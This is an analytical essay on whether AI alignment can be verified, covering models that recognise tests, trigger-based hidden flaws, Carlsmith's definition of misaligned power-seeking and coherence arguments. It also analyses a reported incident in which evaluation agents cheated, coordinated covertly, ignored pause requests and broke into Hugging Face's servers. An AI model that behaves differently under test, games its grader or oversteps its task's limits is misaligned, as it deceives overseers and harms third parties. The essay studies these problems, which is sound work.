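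Analyzing the same results more cleverly would not help. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that is unsafe only on triggers. Both produce identical outputs until a trigger appears in testing, so any estimate of the risk must be badly wrong for at least one of them. With the numbers in the snow example, the theorem implies an expected error of at least 22 percentage points.

Testers can seek out snowy conditions. Srivastava's limit for testers who choose their own inputs is far weaker, and the minimum error it guarantees is at most a quarter of ε. Proving a large gap for these testers requires assuming that deployment contains a secret signal that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing time could find. Testers can therefore address ordinary gaps by testing the missing condition, but someone has to think of that condition first.

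Carlsmith doubts that developers could make the two sets of inputs match for a strategically aware system. The world changes, partly because of what the system does. Deployment may also give the system more real influence than it had in testing, and a sophisticated system might recognize that difference.

### Models that recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that frontier models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of real use substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). That paper also distinguishes recognizing a test from saying so in written reasoning and from acting on it.

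Measured rates of evaluation awareness vary widely. In an OpenAI training run that the company studied with Apollo Research, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports lower rates for six openly available models, each of which produced 3,000 answers to prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Depending on the model, 0.2% to 6.1% of answers contained any sign of awareness, and most signs were weak or ambiguous. No model showed explicit awareness or a change of strategy in more than 0.2% of its answers. Training seems to matter here too, since one model's share rose from 0.5% before fine-tuning to 3.7% after the first stage.

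These frequencies include only the recognition that models write down, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Recognition matters if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it sometimes does. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) manipulated models' internal representations of being in a test, and this changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful prompts on safety benchmarks. Models may therefore behave safely on benchmarks partly because they recognize the test.

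Even very simple systems can come to pass tests by behaving differently during them. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit the replication rate of simulated organisms. Ofria measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. When he randomized the test inputs, they evolved a way around that too. Selection by test results favors whatever passes the test, even if no organism plans to pass it. A flaw that shows only outside tests is therefore more likely in a system selected for its test results than in one chosen at random.

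### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, goes much further and argues that no evidence can establish that a language model is aligned. He presented the argument as a proof in the journal *AI & Society* and summarized it in a 2025 *Scientific American* article, "AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals."

Arvan considers the number of situations a model could face to be infinite for practical purposes, and researchers can examine only a tiny subset of them. For any aligned function that fits their observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit just as well and differ from it only in cases nobody has examined. For example, he compares "tell humans the truth" with a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lies from then on. Any observation before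 that date fits both functions. He concludes that researchers cannot know whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves, and that looking inside the model does not help.

That date has passed without a seizure of power, but the problem returns if we choose a later date. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for inductive reasoning in general. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald not examined before that time must be blue to be grue.

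The argument shows that finite evidence never makes alignment certain. Arvan also makes the stronger claim that if language models were misaligned, people would *probably* find out only after the models had hidden it for long enough to cause harm. Counting the functions that fit the data cannot support that "probably", because their number doesn't show which of them training is likely to produce. To justify it, he says that models learn to reason strategically and that the best strategy for a model with a misaligned goal is to hide it. This may be right, but it is a claim about how trained models pursue goals and needs its own evidence.

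His stronger argument is that no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no safety test has measured how one would behave with it. Researchers can simulate such power, but a model that detects the simulation may behave differently than it would with real power, and they cannot safely give a model real power as a test.

### Claims from undecidability

Other impossibility claims draw on the theory of computation. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) imagine a verifier, a program that takes the code of any AI model and correctly reports whether all of the model's outputs are aligned. They then describe a model that runs a built-in copy of the verifier on the model's own code. If the report is "aligned", the model produces a misaligned output, and if the report is "misaligned", it produces only aligned outputs. The verifier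 is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. This is an instance of Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do.

The theorem concerns a verifier that works for arbitrary programs, but Melo and colleagues are fairly optimistic about particular ones. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always halts. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle settle the question by checking all 2^L possible inputs. This is hopeless in practice, since even a 125-character text takes up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10^301 different inputs.

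They also propose a design that avoids the search. A judging function inspects every output before release and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. The system is then aligned by construction to the extent that the judging function captures what people want, and writing that function is the hard part. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may never halt, which can break the guarantee, so designers have to cap the number of steps. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), again urges developers to build guarantees into the architecture instead of trying to verify arbitrary models afterwards.

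Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that someone could verify a fixed, finite system at a given moment, but replies that this is not enough. An AI that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and no general algorithm can determine from today's certificate whether the verified property will still hold after the next rewrite. Assigning a second general AI to supervise the first only raises the same question about the supervisor. On this view, only a system that has stopped changing its behavior can have a lasting certificate.

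These results mainly affect full PS-alignment. Running a system on the finite list of inputs it receives in its lifetime would show whether it is practically PS-aligned, but nobody has that list beforehand. This is a problem of prediction, and explaining it doesn't require a theorem about computation.

Verification can also be hard for systems that always halt. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies several questions about a network's behavior on every input as co-NP-complete. A computer can answer these questions, but no known method is fast in all cases. Großmann, who argues that alignment is unsolvable in general, grants that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

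### Bridges and people

If these arguments showed that nobody could reasonably trust an AI system, they would also count against trusting many other things. Every load test a bridge has passed is consistent with its collapsing next week. An employee who has been honest for twenty years may be waiting to steal until they have access to the right account. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to AI, yet engineers have proved that particular compilers meet their specifications, because they wrote those compilers with a proof in mind.

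People ignore the Tuesday hypothesis because nothing about steel or concrete would make it true. In induction, many hypotheses fit the evidence, and people normally give most weight to those with a plausible cause. So the reply to Arvan is that fitting the data is not enough reason to worry about a misaligned function.

But some misaligned functions have a plausible cause. Carlsmith points out that a bridge never tries to appear safer than it is, whereas a strategic system with bad objectives could gain by passing its tests. This makes "behaves well until it has an opportunity" a much more serious hypothesis than the Tuesday collapse. He adds that engineers design bridges and planes part by part from physical principles they understand, while developers of neural networks search for a system that performs well and often cannot explain how it works. He qualifies this contrast by noting that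 it is an empirical question how much of the safety of older technologies came from understanding and how much from trial and error.

People are a closer comparison than bridges, since they can deceive. Arvan embraces this comparison and thinks AI systems can behave adequately only in the way humans do, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior. But this proposal also relies on finite evidence. Anyone who expects a model to respond to deterrence next year is extrapolating from how it has responded so far, and infinitely many functions fit that record but predict different behavior in the future. Anyone who accepts induction as support for deterrence should therefore also give test results some weight.

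Trust in people also rests on conditions that may not hold for AI. Humans are built alike and have thousands of years of experience with one another, and no single human is strong enough to overpower everyone else. An employer who misjudges an employee can lose a lot of money but can usually correct the mistake.

### Relying less on test results

Interpretability researchers use a model's internal states to try to work out what it is computing. This partly answers Arvan, because a model can compute two functions differently even if they agree on every observed output. A model that will start lying on a certain date must somehow represent the date and connect that representation to lying. The experiments on evaluation awareness suggest that researchers can sometimes find and manipulate a representation of this kind. But they usually find only what they know to look for, and they can check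 their tools on only a finite set of cases.

Srivastava estimates how much a probe of a model's internals would help. If the probe correctly classifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the risk in deployment to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. But the analysis assumes the tester can sample inputs from deployment, which a developer cannot do before release. And one percentage point of a billion inputs is 10 million, so a probe this accurate could reveal a common hidden flaw but not a rare one.

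Restricting the inputs can remove the need to extrapolate. A simple grid controller that receives only 20 yes-or-no signals and keeps no memory of earlier inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so its developer can test every one. APS systems are attractive largely because they can handle open-ended work, so restrictions this tight would remove much of the reason to build them. Whether looser restrictions work depends on how capable the system is. Carlsmith compares them to hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. If the contractor were a better hacker, the precaution might fail without the employer knowing. Filters that screen out dangerous inputs also have limits in the worst case. Großmann cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

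A *safety case* combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power have long required safety cases. For the grid controller, the main claim might be that it cannot cause a lasting loss of control over the grid. The developer could support this claim by showing that the controller has no connection to other computers, that operators can disconnect it within a minute, and that it rarely misbehaved in tests.

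Part of a safety case can hold for every input without anyone predicting what the system will do. If the controller has no route to other computers, it cannot take them over on any input, whatever its objectives. It might still try, and misaligned power-seeking means active efforts, whether or not they succeed, so it could fail the standard of practical PS-alignment and still be safe to use. A safety case can therefore justify a deployment without settling whether the system is practically PS-aligned.

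They are weakest where their parts depend on one another. Suppose 10,000 clean tests put the controller's lapses at no more than 300,000 in a billion inputs, and its safeguards fail once in 1,000 times. If lapses and safeguard failures are independent, at most about 300 lapses get through. Many more could get through if a strategic system waits until the safeguards are down. Großmann makes a similar objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) to derive quantitative guarantees from a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee holds only if the model of the world is accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

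### Which way the objection points

Because unseen inputs are hard to judge, a claim of misalignment can become untestable. If someone treats bad test results as proof of misalignment and good ones as a sign of deception, no result could count against the claim. Hindsight creates a similar problem. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The invention would have fitted everyone's intentions at the time, but if Transformers later caused severe harm, a critic who judged by outcomes could call the system that invented them misaligned.

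Carlsmith's definition mostly avoids this problem because it refers to the designers' intentions. The exception is his "unwanted" test for situations the designers never considered, since people can easily judge these differently once they know the consequences. Someone who claims that a system is waiting for its chance can make the claim testable by saying beforehand what would count as a chance, what the system would do with it, and what signs should be visible inside the model.

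The same uncertainty can support caution. A system may be unsafe even if nobody can tell, and premise 3 depends largely on faults that developers miss. Carlsmith compares powerful misaligned systems to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. Because there is so little room to learn from mistakes with such a virus, the building that stores it should withstand a nuclear attack, which nobody asks of a bridge. Großmann also recommends caution, but he wants to make institutions more resilient now instead of waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come.

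Ignorance about unseen inputs can justify caution without supporting premise 3. A developer can sensibly refuse to release a system with a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw while believing that it is very probably fine. That ignorance is not evidence that systems without such flaws are much harder to build than attractive systems with them. Such evidence would have to show that training tends to produce the flaws that tests miss, which is far more likely if AI systems have goals that persist from testing into deployment.

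## What the definition of power-seeking assumes about goals

Carlsmith wrote his definitions so that a system could meet them without having persistent goals. His definition of misaligned power-seeking covers *active efforts* by an AI system *to gain and maintain power*, in ways its designers *did not intend*, arising from *problems with its objectives*. These are four separate requirements, and some of them assume more about goals than they appear to.

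### Active efforts

Things can gain power without trying to. If all the drivers in a city come to rely on one navigation app, the app has a lot of influence over traffic that it made no effort to get. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which spreads and resists cleaning without trying to do either. He also lists increasing human reliance on a system as a possible form of power-seeking, so the same reliance can count as power-seeking or not, depending on how it came about.

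An effort is active only if the system acts as it does because of where the action leads. One way to check is to change the situation so that the action no longer leads there, and see whether the system stops. A burglar stops trying a door once he learns that there is nothing inside to steal, which suggests that his effort was active, whereas floodwater keeps pressing on the door whatever is inside.

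Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one yields good predictions, so nothing inside the system has to resemble human deliberation. He describes such systems as actually planning because, by hypothesis, the predictions would be the same whether a system planned or only behaved as if it did.

Carlsmith does not assume that the system has an explicit objective function, maximizes expected utility (always chooses the action with the best probability-weighted average score), or has constant or long-term goals. The system may have no aims between tasks. It may do nothing except answer questions, and its plans may concern only how to use its own computing resources. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that outsiders can easily tell whether a system is planning.

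This makes the clause easy to satisfy in one respect, because a system whose goal lasts ten minutes can make an active effort for ten minutes. Whether capable agents must have more coherent goals than that is a separate question.

The predictive standard is harder to apply when people have seen a system in only a narrow range of situations. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither team got any direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room.

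Carlsmith presents this as a rudimentary discovery that resources are useful, but he says it isn't clear how much planning to attribute to the agents. They may have modeled what the seekers would do with the ramp, or training may have left them with a habit of locking ramps away. Both explanations predict the same moves in the original game. If the experimenters made the walls too high for any ramp, a planner would ignore the ramps, but an agent acting from habit would still lock them away. So whether a system is "close enough" to a planner depends on which situations the predictions have to cover, and Carlsmith does not specify them.

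### Gaining and keeping power

Carlsmith's examples show that either gaining or maintaining power is enough to meet his definition, although the phrase "gain and maintain" suggests that a system must do both. What the system gains or keeps must also be useful for many different purposes, as money is. The answer key to one exam wouldn't count, because it helps only the people taking that exam. His examples are looser than his definition, though, because they include gaining unauthorized sources of information, whether or not the information is useful for many purposes.

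A system can also gain power while pursuing something else. For example, an office assistant that needs one file might be able to reach it only by obtaining an administrator's password that opens everything on the network. The assistant has sought power if that means deliberately obtaining something that is in fact power, but not if it means wanting power as such. Carlsmith's argument depends on the first, broader reading, because he predicts that systems will pursue power as a means to other goals. But an assistant that wanted only the file may have no interest in the password afterwards, so the broader reading includes systems that would give up their power without resisting.

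The clause also does not require that power be sought as a means to something else. If training led a system to value money for its own sake, the system would satisfy the clause, even though Carlsmith's argument concentrates on instrumental reasons. The clause sets no minimum amount of power. As Thorstad points out, most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, and he himself hopes to receive his salary every month. The clause excludes very little by itself, so the definition relies mostly on the clauses about intentions and objectives to distinguish earning a salary from staging a coup.

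### Unintended, unforeseen and unwanted

Whether a behavior is intended is a fact about the designers, not the system. Two identical systems could behave identically, yet only one would be seeking power in an unintended way if the other's designers had planned for that behavior.

Designers can intend behavior they do not foresee. AlphaGo's developers could not predict its every move, but Carlsmith notes that they still intended, at a higher level, for it to play well. By a convention he adopts, designers can also foresee behavior without intending it, as when they release a system despite expecting a power grab. The table compares several cases.

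| Behavior | Did the designers foresee it? | Did they intend it? | Did they want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo plays a strong and surprising move | No | Yes, as part of playing well | Yes |
| A trading system loses money on a share | They expected some losses, but not this one | No | No |
| A system grabs power after a release its designers knew was risky | Yes | No, by Carlsmith's convention | No |
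| A robot reacts badly to an asteroid impact | No | They had no intention either way | No |
| A system seizes a government because its designers told it to | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AlphaGo case is easy because everyone agrees that winning at Go is the level of description that matters. Open-ended tasks have no obvious level. If a designer tells a system to raise money by any legal means and it buys a television station to do so, it has done what she intended when its behavior is described as "raising money", but something she never considered when it is described as "acquiring a broadcaster". People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the behavior was unintended.

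Carlsmith considered using "unwanted" instead, but thought it would cover too much. He might want AlphaStar, a system that plays the computer game StarCraft, to play better or to help him find love, but its failure to do either is not a safety problem. The clause about objectives weakens this objection because it already excludes failures of competence. AlphaStar's weak play would therefore not count, although its failure to help him find love might. Carlsmith also rejected "catastrophic", because some catastrophes have nothing to do with power-seeking, and a seizure of power in a laboratory can matter even if it does little harm.

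### Faulty objectives or faulty beliefs

The last clause makes the strongest assumptions. Unintended behavior can arise from problems with a system's objectives only if the system has objectives, they are distinct from its beliefs and skills, and they explain what it did.

Carlsmith can blame competence when his trading system buys a share that then falls, because he takes it as given that the system was trying to make money. But its owner sees only the purchase. Suppose the share will either gain $10 or lose $10, and the true probability of a gain is 40%, so that buying it loses $2 on average. An overconfident trader wants exactly what its owner wants but puts the probability of a gain at 60%. It expects to make $2:

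0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A greedy trader knows that the probability is 40%, but its training has left it counting every dollar gained as two. It gives the purchase the same score:

0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2

Both traders buy the share. By Carlsmith's definition, the greedy trader's purchase is misaligned and the overconfident trader's is not. A longer record of purchases might not help the owner tell the two traders apart, because a trader that always doubled the odds of a gain would make the same choice as the greedy trader on every bet with one possible gain and one possible loss.

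The owner could learn more by telling both traders the true odds. If the overconfident trader believes her, it will stop buying, while the greedy trader will keep buying. She could also ask each for its forecasts, or look inside the systems for a representation of the probability. But comparing a trader's choices before and after she tells it the odds shows whether the fault was in its beliefs or its objective only if the objective stayed the same, and learning the odds could change it.

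A system can satisfy Carlsmith's definition even if its objectives change. But anyone who wants evidence about whether those objectives caused its behavior has to assume that they last at least from one test to the next. People who apply the definition therefore assume more stability than Carlsmith's list suggests.

It is also hard to say what makes the overconfident trader aligned. Carlsmith credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with observing that, given the trader's false beliefs, its owner would be better off if it tried to *lose* money, because it would then turn down the share and save her $2 on average. So an aligned objective cannot just be the one that produces the best results given what the system believes. Carlsmith thinks the word "aligned" plausibly depends on a common-sense picture that people have of objectives and capabilities together.

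Some faults are hard to assign to either objectives or competence. Carlsmith's electrical grid system, which never considers plans for gaining power, might have a limited search or objectives that rank such plans very low, and he calls the distinction blurry. Misbehavior can be just as hard to classify. An agent that uses a colleague's login without asking may give no weight to permission, which is a problem with its objectives. Or it may never have thought about permission, which looks more like carelessness, unless it didn't think about it because it didn't care.

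Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of these attributions. He doubts that the distinction will always be deep but still considers it useful. He suggests that, if necessary, people could discuss unintended behavior instead of alignment, or just catastrophic behavior, whatever its source.

Removing the clause about objectives would change which systems count as dangerous. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Bob wants to maximize paperclips and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred remains fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximize paperclips, even if his attempts destroy paperclips or kill Bob. Without the clause, Fred's honest mistakes would be classed with deliberate betrayal.

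Some writers define misalignment by goals alone. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. On their definition, a system with a bad goal is misaligned even if it never acts on that goal. Carlsmith requires both the behavior and an objective that explains it, so his definition is stricter, and it is harder to verify that a system meets it.

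### Definitions that assume less

Defining power-seeking by its effects would avoid the attribution problem but misclassify some systems. Under this definition, a system would seek power if running it left the system with more power or people with less. An observer could check this without knowing the system's aims. But the navigation app would count as seeking power, and a system that attempted a takeover and failed would not.

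Carlsmith accepts that people can talk directly about AI systems causing unintended catastrophes, without mentioning agency or objectives, but he worries that this gives no reason to expect such catastrophes. He sketches an alternative based on behavior. It applies if a system promotes some type of outcome in many complex circumstances, and this behavior should generalize to a new circumstance where gaining power would also promote that outcome. One should then expect the system to seek power there. This argument doesn't mention objectives, but it depends heavily on the claim that the behavior should generalize. Carlsmith notes that the case for expecting power-seeking is weaker if developers trained the system to produce those outcomes without observable power-seeking.

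He also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and says "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that suits its objective, whatever that objective is. The formal theorems about power-seeking develop a version of this idea.

Defining power-seeking as keeping one's options open includes a lot of ordinary prudence, such as a student choosing a broad degree or an assistant saving a backup before editing a file. The definition also depends on how one counts options. A shopper choosing among 500 brands of cereal has less power than a president choosing between war and peace, despite having more options. And the definition can miss agents that gain power by taking options away from others. When the hiders in a game of hide-and-seek lock up a ramp, they have one less thing to move around, but the seekers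 can no longer use it. One could count only the options that help the hiders win, but this would bring their objective back into the definition.

A third approach is to call a system power-seeking if power would help it achieve its objectives. This definition still refers to objectives but doesn't require any effort, so it includes systems that never do anything to gain power. Carlsmith notes that even systems with unproblematic objectives have incentives to seek power, although those objectives can rule out unacceptable ways of getting it. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

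Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Defining power-seeking by incentives merges the two claims, which would make the prediction that agents will seek power nearly trivial. It also leaves out agents that seek power by mistake, when power would not help them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

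OpenAI's agents made such a mistake in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specified weakness in some software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to exploit in this way.

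Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found one another and soon worked out how to derive the flag for any task. They thought the flags alone were not enough, because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this scorer worked.

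OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on ordinary cheating and names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also reports that many agents kept working on the intrusion days after finding the correct flag because of their reasoning about the grader. The intrusion gained these agents nothing, because the grader did not check their method and would have given them a perfect score if they had submitted their flags.

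The agents made active efforts. They worked for days, divided the labor and looked for workarounds when something failed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. But METR later examined the agents' written reasoning and found that they realized the activity was unethical and outside the scope of their task. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require malice in any case.

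It is less clear whose efforts these were. Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of many interacting parts, so the whole group might count as one system. But OpenAI reports that agents interfered with each other's work, some ignored requests to pause, and others refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Treating each agent as a separate system is simpler and still leaves hundreds of them making active efforts.

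Whether they sought power depends on how one reads that clause. If power had to be what the agents ultimately wanted, most of them would not qualify, because information about one benchmark's scorer is useful to almost nobody else. But on the way they obtained internet access, credentials and control of other people's servers, which would help almost anyone do almost anything online. Carlsmith's list of examples includes escaping containment, hacking and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. His argument is about systems that seek power for the sake of something else, so METR's finding about motive doesn't exclude the agents.

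Some agents came closer to seeking power because it is generally useful. OpenAI reports that these agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, credentials and other capabilities that might help the collective. But METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, and some of these agents crashed or ended their runs. This hardly looks like self-preservation, a standard example of an instrumental goal. Carlsmith says an agent may have instrumental reasons to promote copies of itself or other agents with similar objectives. That could explain the sacrifices, but if the hypothesis can explain both self-preservation and self-sacrifice, observing either one is only weak evidence for it.

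The computer scientist Cal Newport, writing before the two reports appeared, denied that any agent had gone "rogue". He argued that developers design these systems to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. OpenAI did intend its agents to hack, but it did not intend them to hack Hugging Face. METR reports that the agents' instructions made clear that they should use only the specified weakness, and OpenAI says that no human directed their dangerous actions.

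Newport may be right that OpenAI was sloppy, but that does not change whether the intrusion counts as unintended. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a security incident in early July did not understand the significance of this activity, and the evaluations resumed. By Carlsmith's convention, the intrusion would have been unintended even if they had understood the risk and gone ahead.

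The clause about objectives is the hardest to apply. If the agents had known the truth about the grader, most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, because they already had the right flag. In that sense a false belief caused the intrusion, as one caused the overconfident trader's loss. But many of the agents would presumably still have submitted flags obtained in a way their instructions ruled out. The false belief explains why they wanted something from Hugging Face but not why they were willing to break in to get it. METR found that they knew the attack was out of scope, so the better explanation for that willingness is that they gave too little weight to the limits of their task.

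One agent's reasoning is harder to interpret. It held back at first because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. It may have been wrong about who could give permission, since METR notes that agents may have taken messages from their peers as instructions. Or it may have cared so little about permission that it would have accepted any excuse to continue.

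In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, the blogger ndurner reports a more reassuring view from a commentator known as prinz, who called the agents "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned" because they used forbidden means to pursue the goal OpenAI gave them and had no other goal. This would not rule out misalignment under Carlsmith's definition. Objectives can include limits on how to pursue a goal, so a system that cares too little about those limits has a problem with its objectives. ndurner also reports the researcher Herbie Bradley's view that reward hacking (earning a reward in unintended ways) does not imply the more dangerous properties associated with instrumental convergence. This is a good reason not to predict a takeover from the incident, though the agents that gathered capabilities for the collective went beyond simple reward hacking.

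Evidence from training also suggests that the intrusion came from the agents' objectives, or at least from habits that are hard to distinguish from objectives. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. But it also found that the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. If objectives explain the intrusion, they must depend heavily on context. Carlsmith's definition allows for such objectives, but their dependence on context would make the agents' behavior in July a poor guide to what the same model would pursue elsewhere.

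What the agents did is much better established than why they did it. METR's investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on other AI agents to read them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR warns that its account of the original agents' reasoning may therefore be too charitable.

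On balance, the intrusion counts as misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Whether every agent involved also failed the standard of practical PS-alignment depends on what counts as an input. Carlsmith defines inputs as arriving through channels the designers intended, and OpenAI never intended these agents to read each other's messages. He mentions such edge cases but sets them aside. Agents that joined the attack after reading the message board were therefore responding partly to something that may not count as an input. But the cheating that led to the message board began with ordinary task prompts, so the agents that started the cheating failed the standard either way.

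The rival definitions give less stable answers. Under the definition based on effects, the answer depends on when one looks, because the agents gained a lot of access to Hugging Face and lost it within days. Under the one based on options, the agents that took control of servers were seeking power, but the agents that wrecked their own runs to help them were not. Under the one based on incentives, none of the agents were seeking power, because the access could not improve their scores. They would qualify if that definition referred to what they *believed* would help them, but applying it would then require the same judgments about beliefs and objectives that make Carlsmith's definition hard to apply.

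## Whether capable agents must have coherent goals

Carlsmith's definitions allow for a system whose aims last only as long as its current task. Older arguments about AI risk relied on a much stronger claim, that any sufficiently capable agent will have coherent preferences because others could exploit it if it didn't. If that is right, anyone who expects very capable AI should also expect it to have consistent goals, even though the definitions don't require them.

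Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reconstructs the argument and traces it to a 2007 paper by Omohundro. The first premise is that any agent whose choices don't fit expected-utility maximization is liable to pursue a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies. The conclusion is that their choices will fit expected-utility maximization. Writers often add that such agents will want resources and resist being shut down.

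### The axioms and the money pump

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices among gambles with known probabilities fit expected-utility maximization if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, it likes tea at least as much as water.
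- Independence: if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, as long as the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it will give up coffee for a gamble between tea and water when the chance of tea is high enough, but not when it is low enough.

This theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Philosophers connect the two with money pumps. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay 1 unit to swap any of these for one it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C, then B, then A, and it will pay each time. It then has A again but is 3 units poorer, and nothing in its preferences prevents the trader from repeating the cycle.

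An agent that thinks ahead can escape this simple version. Suppose it knows that the trader will make only these three offers and will leave at the first refusal. If it accepts B at the second offer, it will go on to buy A, and will end up with A after paying 3 in total. If it refuses B, it keeps C and has paid only 1. It prefers C to A, so it will refuse. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between keeping A and buying C for 1. It buys C, which is a trade it wanted, and loses nothing by its own standards.

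Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore sets a stricter test. An argument must show that an agent that violates an axiom but is otherwise rational will end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The book offers such arguments for all four axioms. But they are meant to show what rationality requires, and predicting that AI systems will meet that requirement is a further step.

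### Any behavior maximizes something

Suppose the prediction is correct. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that it would still tell us nothing about what the systems will do. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

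Suppose a utility function gives an agent a score of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, and no other behavior scores higher. A robot that only twitches maximizes this function. So does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", or one that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. None of these agents is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit them.

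The victim of the money pump also counts as coherent, because it may have wanted exactly that sequence of trades. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler has spent money to end up where she began, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

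One could rule out such cases by requiring that utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. A traveler who cared only about where she was would then have wasted her money. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences take this form. He similarly argues that a slightly wrong utility function need not be catastrophic. If the function scores whole histories, a slight error might mean only that somebody stubs a toe. The error becomes dangerous when the function is simple and concerns something general, such as whether people's experiences reflect reality, but to assume such a function is already to assume that the system has a goal.

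In response to the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent, Shah says that it could be in principle, since it might contain machinery that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about people that doesn't follow from the theorem. He also expects a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits inside a machine has to be fairly simple.

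### Incomplete preferences

Shah accepts the coherence arguments but denies that they show much about behavior. Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents lose something by failing to maximize expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage establish which preferences fit expected-utility maximization, but not that agents with other preferences lose anything. *Dutch book* arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

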